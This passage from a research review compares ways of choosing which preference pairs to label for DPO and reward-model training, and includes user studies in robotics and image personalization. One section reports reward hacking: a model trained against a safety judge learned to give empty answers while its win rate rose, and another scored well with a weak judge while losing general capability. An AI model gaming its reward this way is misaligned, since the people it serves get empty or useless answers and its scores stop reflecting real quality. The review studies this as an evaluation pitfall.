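- *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest gap between the upper bound of one answer and the lower bound of the other.

For example, suppose answer A has a predicted score of 3 with bounds of 2.5 and 3.5, B has a score of 1 with bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, and C has a score of 1.5 with bounds of 0 and 3. The predicted gap is larger between A and B, but DeltaUCB selects A and C because their gap could be as large as 3.5. The method therefore still collects comparisons for answers whose scores are uncertain.

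The judge, Qwen3-235B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares answers. They also trained separate reward models on the same pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2.

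They compared their rules with random selection and six other rules. UltraFeedback pairs the best of four random answers with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs answers from two Qwen models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and labels the larger model's answer as better without consulting the judge. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, while DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best answers.

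| Rule | Average quality gap in its pairs | Gain after fine-tuning, in points | Gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

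The four rules with the largest gaps produced by far the best fine-tuned models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more pairs, about 40,000, to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

Some of this advantage depends on how Melikidze and colleagues measured it. DRTS beat random selection by 8.1 points on average, but by 4.7 without AlpacaEval 2, the test that relies on an AI judge's preferences. They also tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the best, which tends to inflate a result. Over five further runs, DRTS still gained an average of 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, far more than the 4.6 for random selection. On RewardBench 2, however, they averaged 27.7 and 28.2 over five runs, about the same as random selection. Those runs may have used settings chosen for fine-tuning, so it is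 unclear whether the two rules train better reward models.

The training algorithm mattered more than the selection rule. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two alternatives, the advantage of DRTS over random selection fell from 8.1 points to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, and the SimPO figure is about the size of the variation between SimPO runs. With all 60,000 pairs, random selection with SimPO gained 16.6 points, more than DRTS with DPO. DRTS still needed far fewer pairs than random selection to approach its best result.

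DeltaQwen had the highest gain under DPO without using any labels, which also counts against the argument that selection makes labels more valuable. Most of the benefit under DPO may come from showing the model a good answer next to a bad one, in pairs where the better answer could be guessed without a label. But DeltaQwen's data worked badly for training reward models, and DeltaQwen lost its lead with IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the answers, which always come from the same two models.

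### When random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in *online DPO*, where the model being trained keeps writing new answers to compare. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The three tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples each. The settings imply about 10,000 labelled pairs per run.

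Their active rule, APL, follows the one by Muldrew and colleagues. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's answers are most unpredictable. From these prompts, it then picks the answer pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. The second step favours these pairs over near-ties, even though Oh and colleagues call the rule uncertainty-based.

Four kinds of judge provided labels and determined how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. They were DeBERTa, a small, older reward model; Skywork, a strong recent one; Beaver, which specializes in safety; and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table shows how often APL had a higher average win rate than random selection.

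| Judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Beaver | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Skywork | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Random selection won 17 of the 27 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the total does not show that APL is worse. But with GPT-5 judges, random selection won all six comparisons, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. On general instructions, APL's win rates with these judges were between 49% and 52%, so training had barely improved the model.

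Oh and colleagues also measured general capability with seven standard benchmarks, where the win rates proved misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver as the judge. Its answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate had risen above 70%, presumably because a safety judge scores an empty answer higher than a potentially harmful one. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa as the judge responded to a question about what naphthalene does by making a remark about a rigged election.

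APL seemed to prevent some of these failures. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness with Beaver, random selection lost an average of 9.6 points on the benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while APL lost nothing. Random selection's figures are close to what two normal runs and one that lost about 28 points would produce. Across all 27 comparisons, the average loss was more than 5 points in seven cases for random selection and in three for APL. For Llama on general instructions with DeBERTa, however, APL lost an average of 9.4 points, while random selection gained 1.1. With three runs per case, a few unlucky seeds could account for the difference.

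Oh and colleagues suggest that APL adds little because modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, and because their own answers make good training data even when drawn at random. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, since none of them tried the same rule on a different pool. Oh and colleagues note that they tried only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Selection might help larger models even less, or larger models might respond differently to training.

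### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Lin and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers come from | The model in training | 30 other models | The model in training |
| Active rule favours | New gradient directions | Large gaps predicted by a reward model | Unpredictable prompts, then large gaps implied by DPO |
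| Labelled pairs | 50 per round | Up to 60,000 in the main test | About 10,000 |
| Labeller | Reward model | Qwen3-235B | Four kinds of judge |
| Main measure | Score from the labeller | Four benchmarks | Win rate and seven benchmarks |
| Active against random | Better | Much better with DPO | About equal or worse |

The candidate pool probably explains much of the difference between the last two columns. Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS with different sets of models writing the answers. With all 30 models, the gain was 11.2 points. With only the 15 largest, it fell to 1.7, less than random selection achieved with the full pool. With five large and five small models, it was 9.0. Selecting for large gaps can only help if the pool contains them, and answers from a single model are likely to be more alike.

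The number of answers per prompt also limits the gap. If the scores of one model's answers follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of three answers differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of 200 differ by about 5.5.

The pool cannot be the whole explanation, because ActiveDPO beat random selection with only three answers per prompt from a single model. The rules also measure gaps differently. The reward that DPO implies for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has changed since training began. At the start, every implied reward is therefore zero, and APL's second step has no gaps to compare. Later, a large gap means that the model has already learned a strong preference between the two answers, which is often a reason not to ask about them. DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid this problem because their scores come from a separate reward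 model.

Lin and colleagues make a similar criticism of the rule by Muldrew and colleagues. In their tests, the rule did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. They suggest that selecting pairs with large gaps picks out the model's mistakes early in training, but later picks out pairs it already gets right. So the two papers mostly agree about this rule, and the negative result of Oh and colleagues is little evidence about selection by gradients.

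Budget size may also matter. ActiveDPO picks one pair in 60 and gets labels 50 at a time, so each choice has a large effect on what the model learns next. With 10,000 labels, even random selection covers the common kinds of prompt well.

However, labels are not always easy to count. ActiveUltraFeedback's total leaves out the many earlier preferences used to train its starting reward model. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) counts more strictly by including the random labels its method needs to get started. It also counts a pair judged on three qualities as three labels, which the paper notes would be wrong if a person could give all three judgments at once.

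The evidence for ActiveDPO is weaker than the evidence for ActiveUltraFeedback because of how Lin and colleagues scored it. For WebGPT, they used the same reward model to label the pairs and score the results. This was the version of DeBERTa that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge, and Oh and colleagues found that models could earn high scores from it while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks. Lin and colleagues report no tests of general capability, so we cannot tell whether the higher rewards came from better answers.

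ActiveUltraFeedback also relies on an AI judge for its labels. That judge agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data, where chance is about 50%. It is also one of the 30 models that write the answers, so it sometimes scores its own answers. But the gains in mathematics and truthfulness would be hard to explain if the fine-tuned model had only learned to produce answers the judge scores highly.

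### The compute cost of selection

Active selection needs fewer labels but more computing time. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection, about 20 times as long. The settings imply roughly 156 cycles per run, so a full run would take almost 8 hours with APL and 23 minutes with random selection.

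The extra time costs about $30, assuming the graphics chip costs $4 per hour. Human labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 at ten cents each, the lowest price mentioned earlier. APL would then pay for itself if it saved 3% of the labels, but it did not save labels consistently in these tests. If a small reward model provides the labels almost for free, even a large reduction in labels would save little money.

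Selecting answers takes little of the compute in ActiveUltraFeedback. For the full set of about 60,000 prompts, Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU-hours for writing the answers, 600 for judging all of them and 32 for the selection loop. In practice, the judge would only need to score the two selected answers per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours. Most of the compute would then go to writing 30 answers per prompt, of which training uses only two.

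Random selection can choose the two models before they write anything, so it would need about 80 GPU-hours for 60,000 prompts, including the judging. DRTS would need about 112 GPU-hours for 10,000 prompts. Leaving out fine-tuning, the extra 32 GPU-hours would save 50,000 labels, worth $5,000 at ten cents each. This is a much better trade than the one in online DPO, but it depends on having a varied set of models to write the answers.

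ActiveDPO needs more computation per pair than APL because it calculates gradients as well as predictions. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost far more than this extra computation. That is plausible for expert labels, but their experiments used labels from a reward model and did not measure the trade-off.

### Near-ties and large gaps as training data

The theoretical results on fixed lists favoured asking about near-ties when the goal is to predict every pair correctly. ActiveUltraFeedback instead gets its best results from pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Other studies of DPO also disagree about which kind of pair works better.

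*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends small gaps. Its argument is that, as when fitting a preference vector, a more surprising answer changes the model more. If m is the implied reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the size of the change is proportional to

1 − 1 / (1 + e^−m)

This is about 0.05 when m is 3, 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.95 when m is −3.

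*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports the opposite. It compares three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, grouped by whether an AI judge's scores for the pair differ by 1, by 2, or by 3 or more. Models trained on pairs with larger gaps consistently did better. The paper attributes this to noise, since a judge's occasional mistake can reverse a near-tie but is unlikely to reverse a gap of 3.

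These two results can both be right because the first measures the gap that the model in training currently implies, while the second measures the gap in quality according to an outside judge. *Less is More* (2025) finds that implied gaps correlate only weakly with those from an external reward model. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that the two measures often contradict each other on the same data, and propose selecting pairs by how far the implied gap is from the judged one.

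For example, suppose the first of three pairs has a judged gap of 3 and an implied gap of 0, the second has 3 for both, and the third has a judged gap of 0.2 and an implied gap of 0. Selecting for small implied gaps ranks the first and third pairs equally, and selecting for large judged gaps ranks the first and second equally. The measure of Huang and colleagues selects the first pair, in which one answer is clearly better and the model has not yet learned this. They report that their measure consistently beat the existing ones.

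Some papers disagree that the implied gap should be small. *Less is More* drops any pair with a low gap from either source. However, it calculates the implied gap with a small model trained on a sample of the data, so the gap is a second estimate of quality and does not show what the model in training has already learned. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues that DPO converges faster on pairs with large, consistent gaps in both rewards and probabilities. This argument compares upper bounds on the error, so it does not prove that training on such pairs is always faster.

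The largest score gap is not necessarily the best either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generates 200 answers per prompt and compares pairs from different parts of the score range. In most cases, the best pair combined an answer two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below it. For one Llama model, this raised the win rate by about 3 points over the usual way of choosing pairs. Small gaps did poorly. In ActiveUltraFeedback, MaxMin had the largest gaps but slightly lower gains than DRTS. An extreme score may come from an error by the judge, or the answer may be so bad that the model being trained would never have written it.

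A calculation shows why estimating preferences and improving a generator call for different pairs. Suppose the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks the better answer with probability p. Suppose also that the model in training is undecided between the two answers, so each label moves it towards the picked answer with a strength of 0.5. A wrong label moves it away from the better answer, so the average movement towards the better answer is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

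| Gap in quality | Wrong labels | Information about the gap, p(1 − p) | Average movement towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 0.076 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 0.493 |

The third column assumes that the embeddings are equally far apart in every row. A label on a near-tie then gives the most information about the size of the gap, which a program needs if it has to predict every pair correctly. But that label moves a language model in the wrong direction almost as often as in the right one. A generator also benefits much more from avoiding an answer that is 5 points worse than from distinguishing two answers that are 0.1 apart.

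ActiveUltraFeedback shows the same split in practice. InfoMax, which picks the most uncertain pairs, trained reward models about as well as random selection did, but its gain after fine-tuning was tied for the lowest. DeltaQwen had the highest gain after fine-tuning but trained the worst reward models.

Rules that favour large gaps in general quality work poorly for learning what one person likes. Nearly everyone would prefer a good answer from a large model to a confused one from a small model, so we would learn almost nothing about a person's taste from that choice.

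## Studies with people answering live

Recorded answers and AI judges are always available, whereas people answering live take time over each question, get tired and sometimes can't tell which item they prefer. But they can also say whether they like the final pictures or text the program produces, which probably matters more to them than an accurate estimate of θ.

Much of the evidence from people answering live comes from robotics, where they compare trajectories, such as two ways for an arm to reach a plate. Bıyık's thesis covers simulated driving, household robots and leg exoskeletons. Such tasks often have only a few features, like speed and distance from obstacles, so the number of answers they need is a poor guide to how many are needed for images with 768-number embeddings. Findings about which questions people can answer should transfer better, because choosing between two nearly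 identical pictures is as hard as choosing between two nearly identical movements.

### Pairs that are too close to call

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, examined *volume removal*, a popular way to choose questions for robots. The program keeps a set of plausible preference vectors, each with a weight. An answer multiplies each vector's weight by the probability of that answer under that vector, and volume removal looks for the query that is expected to remove the most weight. If p̄_q is the chance that the person picks item q, averaged over the plausible vectors, it maximizes

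1 − (p̄₁² + … + p̄_K²)

For a pair, the maximum is 0.5, reached when both items have an average chance of 50%. Two identical items reach this maximum because either answer halves the weight of every vector, but the answer doesn't make any vector less plausible relative to the others. Bıyık and colleagues prove that K copies of the same item reach the highest possible value for any K.

They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at a local optimum before it reaches a pair of identical items. Those local optima can still be bad questions. Suppose a person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A program that only tries to halve the range would ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody could see the difference.

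Mutual information avoids this because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer, so a question comparing identical items gets a value of zero. It takes about as much computation as volume removal, so there is little reason to keep using the latter.

Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a number δ, the smallest difference in score that people notice:

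P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (s(A) − s(B))))

The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. The table shows the result for δ = 1.

| Gap in scores | Picks the higher-scoring item | Picks the other item | "About equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

An "about equal" answer is useful because it suggests that the person likes the two options almost equally. In simulations of four robot tasks, allowing this answer reduced wrong answers and helped volume removal, but choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning with or without it. The simulated users made far fewer mistakes with mutual information than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. This suggests that random questions were already fairly easy, and that much of the difficulty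 came from the questions volume removal chose.

### Whether people found the questions easier

Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into baskets) and 12 people for a real robot that reached past obstacles. Participants first ranked the features of the task by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, so neither method received all of its answers when people were tired.

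After each question, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how easy it was. They found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that people could not tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in both simulated tasks.

At the end of the simulated tasks, participants watched two trajectories, each optimized for the preferences that one method had learned. They significantly preferred the trajectory from the mutual information method (p < 0.05). This result matters more than the ease ratings, because an easy question is of little use if the program learns nothing from the answer.

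The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it did not include random questions, so it can't show that active selection reduces the number of answers needed. With images and text, entropy sampling has the same flaw as volume removal and could easily fill a questionnaire with near-duplicates.

### Telling people what to look at

Two items that differ in many ways can be easy to tell apart but hard to compare. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) make such comparisons easier by telling people which feature to focus on. In their example, someone has shown a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug gets to a person.

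The program keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it inferred about distance from the person. It also assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about distance from the person, so the program, which uses mutual information to select pairs, chooses ones that differ in that distance. It can also display a request for the participant to focus on distance from the person.

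Twelve people tried four versions of the system, with and without the corrected starting estimate and with and without the explanation. Each person answered 10 questions in each of two tasks per version, or 80 in total, and the program chose each question based on their earlier answers. Both changes significantly improved the learned preferences, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced reported workload, while the corrected starting estimate had no effect on workload.

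Merker and colleagues could measure accuracy because they told participants which preferences to express: keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The study tests how well people apply instructions, and personal taste may be harder to report. Every version also had a correct list of the neglected features, which a program would normally have to infer. All four versions chose their questions actively. Only the simulations included random questions, and the full method learned faster there.

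Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, despite the lower workload. One said they liked balancing the features themselves. The simulations also suggest caution, since continuing to direct attention to a neglected feature helped at first but later made the learned preferences worse. This happened because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others.

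A questionnaire about images could use the same idea. Schacht and colleagues already divide their prompts into slots such as lighting and style, so the program could ask people to compare only the lighting. It would still need some questions about the whole picture to learn how much lighting matters compared with style.

### Saying how an item should change

A person who sees a picture and says "warmer" provides a direction as well as a judgment. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, use such remarks to teach a robot. They first train two networks on pairs of trajectories with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns a trajectory x into an embedding φ(x), and the other turns a remark l into an embedding ψ(l). Training increases

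logistic[ψ(l)·(φ(B) − φ(A))]

for sentences that correctly describe the change from A to B, so the embedding of "move faster" comes to point from slow trajectories towards fast ones.

When a person makes a remark l about item x, the program adds the remark's embedding to the item's. The sum, φ(x) + ψ(l), represents an imaginary improved item. The program then fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the person had preferred this improved item to x. It also treats the improved item as preferable to those that other remarks would have produced, on the assumption that the person mentioned the change they wanted most.

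For example, suppose a picture has the toy embedding (0.1, 0.6) for warmth and detail, "warmer" adds (1, 0), and "more detailed" adds (0, 1). If the person says "warmer", the program infers that they prefer (1.1, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.6) and to (0.1, 1.6). The first preference suggests that the weight on warmth is positive, and the second suggests that it is larger than the weight on detail. One choice between two pictures would provide only one such constraint.

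Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. They gave 20 remarks about single trajectories and made 20 comparisons between pairs. Half the group started with the remarks and half with the comparisons. The trajectories were random in both cases. After every five questions, participants rated the trajectory that the program currently ranked highest.

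Over the session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks than with comparisons (p < 0.05). Scores on a final survey were 23.9% higher on average. Each question took 11.3% less time, even though people had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten people considered remarks time-efficient, and only one said this of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks. The ten people had already used remarks in an earlier study, so they had more practice with them.

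The time saving probably won't carry over to images, because people take in a picture quickly and typing a sentence takes longer than clicking. A saving is more likely with long chatbot answers. Choosing between two of them took 419 seconds in the study mentioned earlier, and if reading took up most of that time, showing only one would save about three minutes.

The method also needs data on how sentences describe differences. For the robot arm, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, most of them variations written by a language model. CLIP already embeds both pictures and text, but it was trained to match captions to whole pictures, so its embedding of "warmer" may not point from cooler pictures toward warmer ones.

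### Active questions against random ones

Hirota and colleagues compared active with random selection in a separate study. Another group of ten people gave 20 remarks about randomly chosen trajectories and 20 about trajectories chosen actively, by mutual information. Their survey scores were 8.31% higher with active selection. They also rated the resulting trajectories higher, but this difference was not statistically significant over the whole session (p ≈ 0.33) or after the last question (p ≈ 0.22).

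Hirota and colleagues blame the small pool of 32 trajectories. If no trajectory appeared twice, a random set of 20 would include an average of 12.5 of the 20 that active selection chose, so the two methods collected similar data. Active selection did help in their simulations, which used hundreds of trajectories and up to 50 questions.

The small number of participants is another problem. A test with ten people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. The study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it doesn't support Hirota and colleagues' claim that it shows active selection is effective.

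### Choosing images and chatbot answers

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method for finding the best answer to one prompt for one person. UserAlign generates 20 texts or 40 images and asks the person to compare them two at a time. Each query pairs the current favourite with the challenger that could beat it by the most under any plausible θ. UserAlign stops when no challenger could win by more than a set tolerance.

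One version of UserAlign allows for mistaken answers and has a guarantee, but its formula is so conservative that, for embeddings of 64 numbers, 95% confidence and a θ no longer than 3, it could not rule out any preference vector until it had about 450 answers. The practical version assumes that people never make mistakes, so each answer eliminates every θ that contradicts it. Pădurean and colleagues report that this version needs only a few questions in tests with simulated and real users.

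Asking easy questions matters more when the program treats every answer as correct. If a person picks the better item 90% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%, and a single mistake eliminates the true θ. The program ignores the eliminations only if they leave no plausible θ. This may not matter to someone who wants one good picture, because a slightly wrong θ can still lead to a picture they like.

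In a larger study, *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collected 7,650 comparisons from six users, who did not know how each image had been made. The users preferred images optimized with the paper's own preference model to the originals, especially when these were tailored to their individual taste.

Optimizing images with HPSv3, the general preference model mentioned earlier, lowered their score in the final ranking from 1016 to 959. If these scores follow the scale used for chess ratings, people would choose the optimized image over the original about 42% of the time. So a model trained on over a million comparisons can still predict poorly what a few particular people like.

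However, the study did not test different ways of choosing questions. The six users had also contributed to the model's training data, so the results don't show how many answers a new user would need.

### Systems in public use

Some public websites select queries too, mostly to rank items for a crowd. *The New Yorker* has sorted entries in its cartoon caption contest with NEXT, a system for running active learning online. Readers rate captions one at a time, and the program shows promising captions more often. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. In 2024, its developers described a rule that favours the pairs of chatbots for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty.

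The theorems about fixed lists apply better to these systems than to a personal questionnaire, because the lists are short enough to search and repeated questions go to different people. Fatigue also matters less because each visitor can leave after a few answers. But the systems estimate average opinion rather than one person's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write the prompts, so the program chooses only which chatbots answer.

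### How much people teach per minute

Most results in earlier sections count answers, but the time a person spends depends on how many questions they see and how long each one takes. A question that teaches twice as much as another but takes three times as long teaches a third less per minute. Skipped questions also take time without providing an answer.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) tries to choose questions that are both informative and easy to answer. A driver first describes what they want from a route, and a language model converts the description into likely weights on features such as safety and scenery. The program then ranks pairs of routes by how uncertain it is about the driver's choice. Starting with the most uncertain pair, a language model checks each pair against the driver's earlier comments about difficult questions, and the program asks about the first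 pair that the model classifies as answerable.

A simulated driver answered the questions, skipping any in which the two routes were too similar on the features that mattered most to the driver. Under this rule, the driver could answer 64% of all pairs, but only 43% of the pairs that the program selected for uncertainty alone. Adding the language model's check raised the 43% to 58%. The table converts these figures into time, assuming that every question, answered or skipped, takes 10.7 seconds, as in the survey of paintings.

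| Selection | Answerable | Answers from 30 questions | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64% | 19 | 16.7 |
| Most uncertain | 43% | 13 | 24.9 |
| Most uncertain, with the check | 58% | 17 | 18.4 |

An answer about one of the most uncertain pairs would have to be about 49% more informative than an answer about a random pair to be worth the extra time, or about 10% more informative with the check. The true figures are probably higher, since people may spend longer on questions they give up on than on questions they can answer.

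The check is only moderately accurate. The language model correctly classified 72% of the answerable questions and 62% of the unanswerable ones. Out of 100 uncertain pairs, it would approve about 31 of the 43 that the driver could answer and 22 of the 57 that they could not. In a second simulation of household tasks, so few of the uncertain pairs were answerable that the check added only two or three answers in 30 questions.

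The driver's initial description was very informative. In a test with random questions, the direction of the estimated weights barely changed as answers arrived, so Mahmud and colleagues conclude that language alone was almost enough to determine it. Real people may describe their preferences less accurately than a simulation does, but anyone who can say "warm colours and soft light" should probably do so before answering any questions. The program can then ask about preferences that are harder to put into words.

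Bıyık and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from each question's mutual information and stopping when even the best question has a negative result. They prove that this is optimal under their model, because previous answers reduce, on average, the information later ones can provide. In the earlier example with two hypotheses about a person, asking a question once provided 0.53 bits and repeating it provided 0.21. If the penalty is 0.3 bits per question and no better question is available, the program should ask it once and stop.

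The difficulty is choosing how many bits to subtract for each second a person spends answering. Suppose one question provides 0.53 bits in 30 seconds and another provides 0.3 bits in 10 seconds. If we subtract 0.005 bits per second, the slow question is better, with 0.38 bits left compared with 0.25. If we subtract 0.015 bits per second, the fast one is better, with 0.15 bits left compared with 0.08. If the person has exactly five minutes, and later questions teach as much as the first, the fast questions provide 9 bits in total and the slow ones 5.3.

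Answering questions can take more effort as people tire during a session. As the estimate improves, the program has to ask about finer differences, so the hardest questions may come last, when people are most tired. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions by mutual information reduced mistakes mainly in the early questions. A program could therefore include some easier questions later in a session, even if they provide slightly less information.

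Researchers can avoid deciding how much people's time is worth by giving every method the same number of minutes. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gave people 15 minutes to create an image, either by editing prompts themselves or by using a system that asked them questions. Replacing manual editing with random questions, under the same time limit, would test active selection. It would also count time savings that a fixed number of questions leaves out. For example, the 11.3% saved in the study of spoken-style remarks would have given people time for about 13% more questions.
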